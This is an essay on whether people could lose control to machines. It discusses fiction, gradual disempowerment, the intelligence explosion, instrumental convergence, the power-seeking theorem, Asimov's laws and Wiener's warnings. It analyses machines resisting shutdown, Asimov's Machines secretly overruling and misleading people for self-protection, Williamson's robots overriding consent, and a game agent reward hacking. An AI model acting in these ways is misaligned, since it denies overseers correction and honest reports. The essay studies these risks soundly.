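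An engineer known as young Rossum builds Robots because people are expensive. He leaves out everything that work does not require, such as feeling happy or playing the piano. Domin, the factory's general manager, says the best worker is the cheapest. One Robot replaces two and a half workmen. The price of a Robot has fallen from $10,000 to $150 in fifteen years, and running one costs three-quarters of a cent an hour, including food. Factories that do not buy Robots will go out of business. Domin admits that every worker in the world will lose their job, but he promises that within ten years goods will be practically free and people will live only to perfect themselves.

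Ten years later, that has not happened. Workers in America have smashed Robots, and people have given the Robots guns to use against the workers. Governments have bought Robots as soldiers and used them in many wars. People have stopped having children, and Dr Gall, who designs the Robots, believes that they are dying out because they have become superfluous. The universities have petitioned for limits on production, but the company's shareholders refuse, governments want larger armies, and manufacturers are ordering Robots "like mad". When Domin's wife Helena asks whether anyone has demanded a complete stop, Gall replies that people would stone anyone who did, because having Robots do the work is more convenient.

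People have lost control by this point, although most Robots still do as they are told. People can see what is happening but cannot agree to stop it. Because no more children are being born, they would die out even without a revolt.

The revolt has a separate cause. Helena pitied the Robots, and at her request Gall secretly made a few hundred of them more like people. One of these, Radius, tells her that he wants to be "master over people". The altered Robots lead the others, who outnumber people by at least a thousand to one and quickly seize the firearms, railways, ships and radio stations. The revolt succeeds because people had already handed the Robots the work and the weapons.

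Domin believes he has one advantage left. The Robots wear out after about twenty years and cannot reproduce, and he has the only instructions for making more. He plans to escape by sea with the manuscript and dictate terms. Butler expected machines to be kind because they would need people, but in the play this need does not save them. Helena has already burned the manuscript, hoping to end production, and the Robots kill everyone except a builder, who cannot work out the formula. Being needed therefore protects people only if the machines realise it in time and act accordingly.

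### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues gave the argument its best-known modern form in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They assume only that machines gradually become better or cheaper than people at most work, including governing. They do not assume that machines revolt, have hostile aims, deceive anyone or suddenly become much more capable.

Proponents of this view note that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers with wages to spend. Governments need taxes, much of which come from people's work, and they need soldiers, police officers and officials who will carry out orders. People who cannot vote can still strike, refuse to pay taxes or disobey, and a government that mistreats them badly enough risks losing the revenue and obedience it depends on. If machines did the work, the policing and the fighting,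 governments would lose much less by ignoring what people want. Laws and elections might survive for a while, but governments would be under less pressure to respect them.

Today, people can often use one institution to correct another, as when voters get the government to regulate a firm that harms its workers. Kulveit and colleagues worry that these corrections would fail if firms, governments and culture all came to need people less at the same time. Firms could use wealth produced by machines to change the law, and machines could write most of what voters read.

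States that live on oil revenue are a rough precedent for governments that do not depend on their people's labour. Many of them tax their citizens lightly and give them little say. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, so such a government can continue to serve its people.

Norway's example suggests the most important objection, which is that people can keep power through ownership and law. Shareholders control firms they have never worked in. Governments in rich countries take great care to please retired people, who do no paid work. If citizens own the machines, or tax those who do, they may keep control even if they lose their jobs. The reply is that ownership protects people only if courts and police enforce it, and Kulveit and colleagues expect those institutions to need people less. Retired people also live among workers who have a reason to protect them because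 they expect to retire themselves. Nobody has seen a whole population try to keep power through legal rights alone, so both sides have a gap in their evidence.

Economists might object that people will always have some work, even if machines are better at everything, because it is most productive to use machines where their lead is greatest and leave the rest to people. This argument from comparative advantage is correct, but it doesn't determine how much the remaining work will pay. It could pay too little to live on, just as horses could still pull carts after 1950 but few owners thought the work was worth the price of the hay.

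A more hopeful reply is that obedient machines could help people protect themselves. A citizen with an excellent adviser could identify and organise against laws that threaten their interests. This would help, but the firms and governments opposing them would have advisers too, and probably better ones. An adviser that serves its client faithfully also gives the client no reason to stop competing, as in *R.U.R.*, where each government that ordered more soldiers was acting in its own interest.

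If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption will be slow, people will have decades to adapt, though they may not use the time well. Butler's scholar thought slowness was part of the danger, because there is never a moment when the loss is obvious. Still, slow adoption should make people safer on balance, because it gives them more chances to notice a mistake and undo it.

Some evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns dependence in individuals. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so some other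 change may explain part of the drop, but it is what one would expect if doctors lose skill when they come to rely on AI.

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion, which fits Butler's claim that people choose what they come to depend on.

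Neither study shows whether governments need people less than they used to. On average, income taxes and social security contributions still make up about half of tax revenue in rich countries, and most of that comes from people's work. The main mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment* is therefore still a forecast.

### Farms and power grids

Hardly anyone thinks that wheat or the power grid controls people, although people depend on both. Eight billion people cannot go back to hunting and gathering, and a large city without electricity would soon be short of clean water. Butler's letter of 1863 concludes that people are slaves to their machines if they cannot destroy them. By that standard, people lost control to farming thousands of years ago.

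People can control something that they could not live without. They can no longer give up farms or electricity altogether, but they can still correct both piece by piece. A government can ban a pesticide, and a farmer can plant something else next year. Grid operators can cut off one district to save the others, and engineers understand the grid well enough to find most faults.

Thinking machines could take away these smaller corrections too. If doctors or engineers no longer practise a skill, they cannot take over when the machine fails, and may not notice that it has failed. If machines also check the work of other machines, people have to take the result on trust. Farms and power grids currently depend at every stage on people who can strike, and whose families eat the food and use the electricity. A grid run entirely by machines would lose that safeguard, even if it worked better than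 the present one.

People may also keep control of every machine and still be unable to change the direction society takes. A firm can switch off its machines at any time, but it may be bankrupt within a year if its competitors keep theirs running. This is partly an old problem, since nobody sets the direction of an ordinary market economy either. Countries have struggled for decades to burn less coal and oil, although they understand the harm and could shut any power station they chose, because each country bears the cost of acting while the others share the benefit. This difficulty arises even though coal and oil have no aims and cannot reason. If people replaced most of their own labour with machines, they would face the same difficulty with less bargaining power, because threatening to stop work would no longer worry anyone.

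## The view that a more intelligent machine would take control

Butler's machines gain power over people without being clever. Alan Turing, citing *Erewhon*, also concluded that machines would take control, but because they would come to think better than people do. *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) describes how people might produce such a machine and what would happen afterwards. Turing gave it as a talk on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme from Manchester in which a panel discussed a guest's talk. The regular panellists included Max Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi.

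### Turing's schoolmaster

Turing proposed starting with a fairly simple machine and educating it. The machine would keep an indexed record, in order, of everything people had said to it and everything it had said and done. To choose what to do, it would look up similar past situations, what it had done in them, and whether the outcome had been good or bad.

A schoolmaster would decide what counted as good or bad by pressing one key for pleasure and another for pain. In a 1948 report, Turing had described how such signals could work. Pleasure tends to fix the machine's way of responding, while pain tends to disrupt it, so that fixed features change or vary at random again. The machine therefore keeps the habits its teacher rewards and tries alternatives to those its teacher punishes. Turing expected it to learn in time to associate other things with pleasure or pain. The schoolmaster would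 then need the pain key less, because the machine would take an angry remark as a warning.

Turing proposed that the schoolmaster should not know how the machine worked. This was a precaution against cheating, since sceptics might suspect a mechanic who both built and taught the machine of planting the answers. He did not think early experiments would need this precaution.

Turing then assumed, for the sake of argument, that people could build such machines. He thought the machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could "converse with each other to sharpen their wits". Unlike people, whose education Turing put at twenty years or more, machines would not have to start again from the beginning with each generation. He concluded that people should expect the machines "to take control" at some stage.

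The fact that a machine is more intelligent than people does not imply that it would take control of them. Clever people often work for less clever ones, and few countries choose their best mathematicians to govern. Chess programs have been better than any human player for about two decades and have no power over anyone. To take control, a more intelligent machine would also need some means of affecting the world and a reason to use it to rule people, and people would have to fail to stop it.

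Turing may have thought that *Erewhon* supplied the missing step, since Butler's machines gain control without wanting it. But he did not say so, and in another radio talk of 1951 the danger he described was partly a loss of pride. He thought people would feel "greatly humbled" as a species even if they could keep the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at the right moments. He compared this danger to the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede people.

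### How seriously Turing meant it

Historians disagree about how to read these passages. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, reviews the main readings and adds his own. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, called Turing's vision of the future "comic-strip stuff". Andrew Hodges, his biographer, compared him to the poet Shelley but also saw something of Frankenstein in him, "the proud irresponsibility of pure science". Proudfoot (2015), in *Mocking AI Panic*, reads Turing as making fun of public alarm about electronic brains, though with "a serious edge".

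Gonçalves argues that Turing was satirizing intellectuals who held power and feared for their position. He points out that Turing made much the same argument every year from 1947 to 1951. In a 1947 lecture, Turing divided the people who would work with a planned computer into masters, who wrote its instructions, and servants, who fed it with cards. He expected the computer to take over the work of both, but said the masters might refuse to give theirs up and hide it behind "well chosen gibberish". In the 1951 talk, before a panel of professors, he again predicted great opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. Gonçalves thinks Turing hoped that machines educated by individuals, rather than by states or large companies, would spread power more evenly.

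The repetition is good evidence that Turing was serious about what machines would be able to do. It is weaker evidence about control, because the 1947 lecture is about who does which job, and Turing referred listeners to a satirical novel when he predicted that machines would take control. The hope about spreading power is largely Gonçalves's reconstruction. Turing also said that the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come "within the next millennium". Proudfoot combines this remark with the prediction that machines would take control, but the two come from different talks, and Turing gave no date for machines taking control. The argument has the same gap whether or not he was joking.

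### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on German codes during the war, had a better argument for why machines would get so far ahead. He traced it to a book review he had published in 1951, and the fullest version is in his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). His ultraintelligent machine would far surpass people at every intellectual activity, including the design of machines, so it could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

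Critics could accept this and still doubt that anyone would build the first such machine. B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, since people can make human brains more easily by having children. Good replied that if people could build a machine with ordinary human intelligence, it was fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

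In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) gives a reason to expect such a small gap. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but human forms appeared only in about the last million. So the hard part should be building a machine with the potential intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more, and one with the potential of a baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. The argument is suggestive, but evolution was changing a brain that already worked, and the time it took may be a poor guide to what a similar improvement to a computer would cost.

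Good also considered a machine that refuses to design a better one because it does not want to be replaced. His answer was to let it improve itself, for example by growing larger. This would keep the intelligence explosion going, but it would not help people control the machine. A machine selfish enough to refuse an order would still be selfish after the improvement, and people would find it harder to overrule.

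I. J. Good's dates were wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. His prediction of the design was much more accurate. He expected a very large artificial neural network that would learn partly by positive and negative reinforcement and handle ordinary language with ease, which is a fair description of the leading AI systems of 2026.

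The intelligence explosion argument is about ability, and Good treated control separately. In an IBM research lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) wrote that the outcome might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". In 1965 he made this a condition, requiring that the machine be "docile enough". If it was, people could stay in charge of machines that far surpassed them.

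An intelligence explosion would still make control harder, because people would have less time to correct a mistake in the first machine's aims. Good saw this in 1959, when he suspected that an artificial brain would be of little use until it neared some critical size, and that a great many excellent ones would follow soon after. He therefore valued work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

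### When improvements add up to an explosion

Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, but this does not follow from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine. Each machine may be a better designer than the last, but the next improvement may also be harder to find. Whether an explosion happens depends on whether the machines' design ability grows faster than the difficulty of improving them.

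Suppose the first redesign takes 12 months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before. If *r* is less than 1, the whole series never takes more than 12 / (1 − *r*) months, however many redesigns it contains. If *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit as redesigns are added.

| Time for each redesign, compared with the last | First ten redesigns | Whole series |
|---|---|---|
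| Half as long | 24 months | Ends within 24 months |
| 0.9 times as long | 6.5 years | Ends within 10 years |
| The same | 10 years | Never ends |
| 1.2 times as long | 26 years | Never ends |

The top row looks like Good's explosion, with redesigns coming faster and faster until they take no time. Real machines could not keep this up, because running experiments and making chips take time. If no redesign can take less than three months, the redesigns take 12, 6, 3, 3, 3 months and so on, so progress speeds up at first and then becomes steady.

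The size of each improvement also matters. If the first redesign makes the machine 10% better, the second 5%, the third 2.5% and so on, even an endless series makes it only about 21% better. But if every redesign doubles the machine's ability, ten of them multiply it by 1,024, even if they take 26 years. Machines could therefore leave people far behind without an explosion, though people would have much longer to respond.

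Economists express the same condition in terms of elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1% change in another. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that the net acceleration of AI depends on the product of the elasticities around each feedback loop. Suppose there is only one loop, in which making AI 10% better raises research output by 5% (an elasticity of 0.5), and 10% more research output makes AI 8% better (an elasticity of 0.8). The product is 0.4, so a 10% improvement in AI leads to a further 4% improvement, then 1.6%, and the gains shrink toward zero, for a total of about 17%. If the product were 1.1, the 10% improvement would lead to a further 11%, then 12.1%, and the gains would keep growing.

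*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a "reproduction number" similar to the one epidemiologists use for disease. If it is above 1, small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. In the paper's model, AI could pass this threshold before anybody notices an acceleration. Progress can also be rapid below the threshold, for instance because companies keep spending more on computers. We therefore cannot tell from the speed of recent progress alone whether an explosion has begun.

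### AI systems doing AI research

By 2026 AI systems were doing much of the work that Good had in mind. One benchmark, CORE-Bench, tests whether a system can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of the benchmark fifteen months later. But Anthropic notes that measuring how much AI is speeding up AI development takes evidence from inside the companies, because public benchmarks cannot show it.

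Some of that evidence concerns how much of Anthropic's code Claude writes. Headlines give different figures, as in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Anthropic's own figure for May 2026 was over 80% of the code it merged. Writing code is only part of the work, so neither share measures how much of the work is automated. The Next Web reports that people at Anthropic now cannot review code as fast as Claude produces it. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which states that the parts of a process that nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole. If writing code took 60% of the time and AI made it ten times faster, the whole process would be only about 2.2 times faster.

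In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to ratings made by Anthropic's own models. In the same month, the company's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The two findings are compatible, because if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

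Outsiders have found it hard to check a company's account of how much AI has sped up its own work. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 and did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an experiment METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had worked 19% more slowly. The tools are much better now, but that does not make people's impressions of them more accurate.

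METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, also objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI research could accelerate greatly before it is fully automated. This omission is important because the loop in Good's argument can become strong while people are still part of it.

Kirgis and colleagues tested research ability more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and companies have released stronger models since. Still,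 the results suggest AI systems are better at carrying out research than at judging what it shows. If that continues, human judgment will be the slow part of the process, and the gains will not compound as Good expected.

Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by calculation. They roughly estimate that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops seem to be strengthening. They add that AI systems might become very good at the benchmarks used in AI research without improving as much at other economically valuable work. Such a narrow explosion would not produce Good's ultraintelligent machine, which has to surpass people at everything.

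According to The Decoder, Anthropic sees three possible futures: progress stalls, AI multiplies what people can do while people still set the direction, or AI systems improve themselves without people. Anthropic places itself on the second path, where a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. In that future, machines would do most of the thinking and people would keep control. Turing's argument gives no reason to rule this out.

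### Instrumental goals

Even after an intelligence explosion, a machine would need a reason to take control. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, proposed one in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He imagined a chess-playing robot whose only goal is to win games. It can't win games if it is switched off, so a robot that plans well enough has a reason to prevent this. More computing power would help it find better moves, so it has a reason to acquire computers and the money to buy them. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because a future version with a different goal would win fewer games. Omohundro called these further goals, which nobody gave the robot, "drives", and expected them in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers counteracted them.

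The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument more general in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which defends two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant machine could have counting grains of sand as its only goal, so we cannot rely on intelligence to make machines kind. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some things are useful for so many final goals that intelligent agents are likely to pursue them whatever else they want. Bostrom's examples were staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and gaining resources. A machine that pursued these far enough would come into conflict with people, who use the same resources and may want to switch it off.

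On this view, a much more intelligent machine takes control because control helps it do whatever it is trying to do, which fills the gap in Turing's argument. The view also answers part of Samuel's reply to Wiener, because instrumental goals are the kind of subsidiary intentions that Samuel accepted that a machine could have. Omohundro's robot can obey its program, as Samuel thought every machine must, and still resist a programmer who tries to turn it off.

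The argument is strongest for machines that plan far ahead, have open-ended aims, and are capable enough to win a conflict with people. A robot that has to win as many games as possible, for ever, can always use more resources, but one that has to win a single game this afternoon gains little from taking over a power station. Seizing power is also risky, because a machine that tries and fails may achieve none of its aims. While people are stronger, even a machine with dangerous aims may do best to cooperate. A machine that answers each question separately, with no aim that lasts beyond the answer, has little reason to avoid being switched off tomorrow.

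### Whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate

Some critics think that arguments of this kind rest on a confusion between intelligence and ambition. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, which is different from wanting something. In people, intelligence comes with a desire for power because both evolved through competition, but a machine that people design need not have such a history. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, similarly argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate "any more than horns do". In their view, that drive evolved in social animals because it helped them survive and reproduce.

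This is a good reply to Turing's argument as he stated it, which moved directly from intelligence to control, and to stories in which a machine suddenly decides to rule. It is a poor reply to Omohundro and Bostrom, who agree that intelligence and goals are separate. Their chess robot does not have the goal of dominating anyone. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the point with a robot whose only job is to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off.

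In a 2019 online debate with Russell about this example, LeCun answered that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended aim without any safeguards. This objection is different from the one about domination, and better. LeCun grants here that some aims would lead a capable machine to resist people, but he relies on designers to choose other aims and to succeed in giving them to the machine.

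The evolutionary argument also depends on people designing machines deliberately, part by part, but training today's leading systems strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. Training differs from natural selection in that developers can reward modesty as easily as ambition. But if a system did better on its tasks by gaining more access or avoiding interruption, training could strengthen those behaviors without anyone intending it. Such systems also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including many descriptions of people who want power, so they may pick up some of the desires that Pinker and LeCun expect machines to lack.

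### What the theorem on power-seeking proves

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version of Omohundro and Bostrom's informal argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They considered a machine in a world with a finite number of states. Each action takes the machine from one state to another, and a reward function gives each state a score. An optimal machine always acts to earn the highest total score over time. Turner and colleagues defined a state's power as, roughly, the average score an optimal machine could earn starting from that state, across many different reward functions. A machine has power in this sense if it is well placed to achieve whatever aim it might have.

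For example, suppose a machine must choose between shutting down, which leaves it in a single "off" state forever, and staying on, which lets it settle in any one of 99 other states. Its reward depends only on the state it ends up in. If 100 different rewards are assigned to the 100 states in every possible order, the off state gets the highest reward in exactly 1% of the orders. In the other 99%, the machine does best by staying on, even though nobody has built a wish to survive into any of the reward functions. Staying on is usually best because it keeps 99 of the 100 possible final states within reach.

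Turner and colleagues proved that this holds much more widely, in any world of this kind where one choice keeps open a suitable copy of the options another choice offers, plus others. For most reward functions, the optimal machine then keeps its options open, which in many worlds means avoiding shutdown. So the expectation that machines will seek power doesn't have to depend on imagining that they resemble ambitious people, as Pinker and LeCun suspect it does.

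However, what is true of most reward functions may not be true of most machines that people will build, because developers do not choose aims at random. Similarly, most possible strings of letters are gibberish, but most books are not. The count also depends on how we describe the world. If we treated the 99 states above as a single state, the machine would stay on under only half of the orders. And if the scores depended on what the machine did as well as on where it ended up, a developer could give a high score to stopping when asked, and an optimal machine would stop.

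The theorem also assumes that machines act optimally. Real systems only approximate this, and a system trained on a reward function may not end up trying to maximise it. Finally, power here means having options, so a machine can gain power without taking any from anyone else. For example, a machine gains power when it leaves a dead end in a maze.

Developers can therefore try to build a machine that accepts being switched off, and the theorem does not show that they will fail. But only a fairly small share of possible machines would accept it. In the example with 100 states, every other machine would do better by staying on.

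## The view that obedience can be built in

A developer who wants an obedient machine can choose its design rather than pick one at random from all possible machines. One design that accepts correction would be enough, because people could copy it. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is usually used as a warning, but it also supports this hope, because it allows a brilliant machine to have the goal of serving people. The machine's makers also have advantages that no parent or employer has. They choose what it learns from, can test it thousands of times before anyone relies on it, and can start again if they dislike the result.

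They still have to turn "serving people" into something a machine can act on. Some of the first detailed attempts appeared in 1940s science fiction magazines, in stories mostly about how such attempts go wrong.

### Asimov's laws

The American writer Isaac Asimov was tired of stories in which robots destroy their makers. He wanted his own to be "machines designed by engineers", in a phrase that Roger Clarke quotes in an essay on the laws. Engineers fit dangerous tools with safeguards, and in 1940 Asimov and his editor, John W. Campbell, worked out safeguards for robots. They first appeared in full in the story "Runaround" (1942), which Asimov (1950) reprinted in *I, Robot*:

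1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey people's orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Asimov's ranking of his laws addresses the problem with Omohundro's chess robot, which resists anyone who tries to switch it off. Asimov's robots also protect themselves, but they must put obeying orders ahead of their own survival.

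In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to keep their station habitable. They find him running in circles around the selenium pool. One of them had given the order casually, so Speedy's drive to obey it is weak. His drive to protect himself is unusually strong, because he was very expensive and the manufacturer had strengthened it. Gas near the pool corrodes iron, so the danger grows as he approaches, and he circles at the distance where the two drives balance. The engineers release more of the gas to drive him back towards them, but this only moves the point of balance. One of them then walks out into heat that would kill him, and the law against letting people come to harm overrides both drives.

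Nothing in Speedy had broken. It was reasonable to give a casual order and to give an expensive machine a stronger drive to protect itself, but nobody had worked out how the two would interact beside a corrosive pool. Asimov's engineers built the laws as pressures of adjustable strength, although his list reads like a strict ranking. They had some reason to, since a robot under a strict ranking would destroy itself to carry out the most trivial order.

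In "Little Lost Robot", another story in the book, people weaken a safeguard. According to EBSCO's summary, the First Law is so sensitive that robots keep scientists away from dangerous work, so the managers obtain a few robots with a relaxed version of it. An irritated scientist tells one of these to get lost, and it hides among dozens of robots that look the same.

### Obedient machines in charge

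"The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in the book, is the most relevant to human control. Four giant computers called the Machines direct the world's economy, and all follow the First Law. Small errors have begun to appear. A steel company has produced too much, a canal is two months late, and a mercury mine is in difficulty. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, notices that each case involves people connected with a movement against the Machines. He suspects them of ignoring the Machines' instructions and wants to ban the movement.

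The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that ignoring the instructions would not help them. Each act of disobedience becomes part of the data for the next problem, so a Machine can allow for it. For example, if a director always makes 10% more steel than the Machine advises, the Machine can advise about 9% less than its target.

Calvin thinks the errors are deliberate. The Machines work for everyone, so they have extended the First Law into a rule against harming humanity. Economic disruption harms humanity, and nothing would disrupt the economy more than destroying the Machines. They therefore have to protect themselves first, and they have eased a few opponents out of influential jobs while hurting each as little as possible. They will not explain this, because doing so would make people unhappy. Calvin admits that she is guessing, and Byerley has no way to check.

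Although no Machine has broken any of Asimov's laws, people here have lost control in every sense. They no longer set the Machines' aims, they cannot follow what the Machines are doing, and their attempts at correction fail. Asimov had ranked self-preservation last, but the Machines now pursue it as an instrumental goal because it helps them protect humanity.

The trouble comes from the order of Asimov's laws, which rank preventing harm above obedience so that nobody can order a robot to kill. But a machine that must disobey harmful orders has to judge for itself what counts as harm, and the more it knows, the more often it will have grounds to overrule people. Putting obedience first would remove this problem, but the robot would then kill on command.

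Byerley finds the situation horrible, and Calvin replies that it may be wonderful. She points out that people had always been at the mercy of economic forces, the climate and the fortunes of war. She is right that they never had full control. But they could sometimes notice a mistake and vote out or dismiss whoever made it, and the Machines' secrecy prevents this.

Jack Williamson had already written a darker version in "With Folded Hands", a novelette in the July 1947 issue of Astounding Science Fiction. Small black robots called humanoids open an agency in an American town under the motto "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". They offer a free trial with no down payment. Their brochure shows a woman bent over a stove, then resting while a humanoid serves her. They say they have eliminated unhappiness on many other planets.

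The humanoids soon take over the work and forbid people to do anything that could hurt themselves. They operate on the brain of anyone who resists, and the person is happy afterwards. Their inventor, Sledge, designed them after one of his discoveries led to a war that destroyed his planet, and he made sure nobody could use them for bad purposes. This precaution also prevents him from correcting them. He tries to destroy their headquarters but fails. They then operate on him too, and he says he is happy.

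Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* contrasts Asimov, who regarded the fear of robots as largely ignorance and superstition, with Williamson, who feared robots that are too eager to help. Both imagined machines whose duty to protect people leaves little room for a duty to obey them. Williamson also raised a problem that better rules about harm would not solve. A machine whose task is to make people content can change either their circumstances or the people themselves, and in both cases they will say afterwards that they are content.

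A designer could add an exception that lets adults take risks they understand. The machine would need to judge whether somebody understands a risk, and it would need further exceptions for risks to other people. Human laws are incomplete in the same way, and they work because judges interpret them and legislatures amend them. Somebody has to interpret a machine's rules too. If the machine does it, people may end up in Byerley's position. If people do it, the machine has to keep accepting their corrections, and Sledge's design prevented that.

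### The purpose people state and the one they have

Norbert Wiener was more concerned with a machine's goal than with the rules that restrict it. In his *Science* article, best known for the dispute with Samuel over originality, he warned that the purpose people put into a machine may be only a "colorful imitation" of the one they really have.

He thought that learning machines might well come to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine could not learn from experience of nuclear war, because the wars it would need to learn from would probably wipe people out first. It would have to practise on war games, as officers do, and a war game needs rules for deciding who has won. If those rules leave out something the country cares about, the machine may win according to the rules while sacrificing everything else, including national survival.

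Wiener's other example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner may go bankrupt with an enormous stock of unsellable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

The owner might not notice in time that his instruction is wrong. Suppose each bottle costs 4 cents to make and sells for 10 cents, and customers will buy 10,000 a month. With a machine that can make only 8,000 a month, he earns $480, and each additional bottle would add to the profit, so "Make as many as possible" works well. If he installs a machine that makes 50,000, he spends $2,000 a month and takes in $1,000. The instruction was always wrong, but the old machine couldn't make more bottles than customers would buy, so the mistake did no harm. An instruction that has worked for years may therefore fail when a more capable machine follows it.

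In *God and Golem, Inc.*, which he finished in 1963, Wiener made this point about engineering in general. He argued that a partial view of what people want had done little harm in the past because machines could not do enough to expose it. He compared automation to magic in folk tales, which grants exactly what people ask for. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death.

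Wiener observed that people normally protect themselves from unwanted results by comparing each stage with what they expected, so they can turn back early. They lose this protection when they cannot inspect a machine's work until it has finished. He said he would hate to ride in the first automatically steered car unless it had a handle for taking over when it headed for a tree. He was less impressed by failsafe devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly, because a designer can make a pump empty itself instead of exploding only after realising that it may explode.

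Writing the purpose down more completely would help, but people often cannot say what they are looking for. In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", expert cotton buyers judge a bale by pulling out a tuft, feeling it, teasing it apart and even touching it with the tongue. They sort cotton reliably into about a dozen classes, but they cannot explain how, so nobody can give the Machines a rule for it.

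For tasks of this kind, Wiener proposed making a person part of the learning process. He did not expect anyone to write complete rules for good translation, so he suggested that an expert translator act as critic and teach the machine through exercises, as a schoolteacher would. Developers now train AI systems partly in this way, by having people rate answers. This method avoids the need for complete rules, but the machine learns whatever the critic approves. If the critic judges a translation by how well it reads and seldom checks the original, training will favour fluent translations even when they are wrong.

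Since long before chatbots, researchers have seen machines earn high scores in ways that defeat the purpose of a task. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. They had assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the boat found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players. The score was a harmless example of Wiener's misstated purpose, and the researchers could see the problem as soon as they watched the boat.

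### The clever slave

Wiener also doubted that a slave could be both as intelligent and as obedient as people want. They want him to be intelligent so that he can help them, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Wiener imagined a Greek philosopher enslaved to a less intelligent Roman, and thought the slave must often have dominated his master's actions instead of obeying his wishes.

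Part of this argument does not apply to machines. The philosopher had interests of his own, such as freedom and comfort, and obeyed because the law and the threat of punishment left him little choice. He had reasons to use his intelligence against his master. A machine with no interests of its own would not. If its only final goal were to do what its owner wanted, greater intelligence would make it a better servant.

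But a devoted philosopher could also have run the household. If the Roman could not judge the philosopher's advice, it was sensible to follow it, and the philosopher would then have decided which choices his master heard about and how attractive each looked. A patient who cannot read a scan depends on an honest surgeon in the same way. This dependence requires only a difference in ability, so it applies to a machine without interests as much as to a slave. The owner can still dismiss the adviser, but he is much less able to tell when he should.

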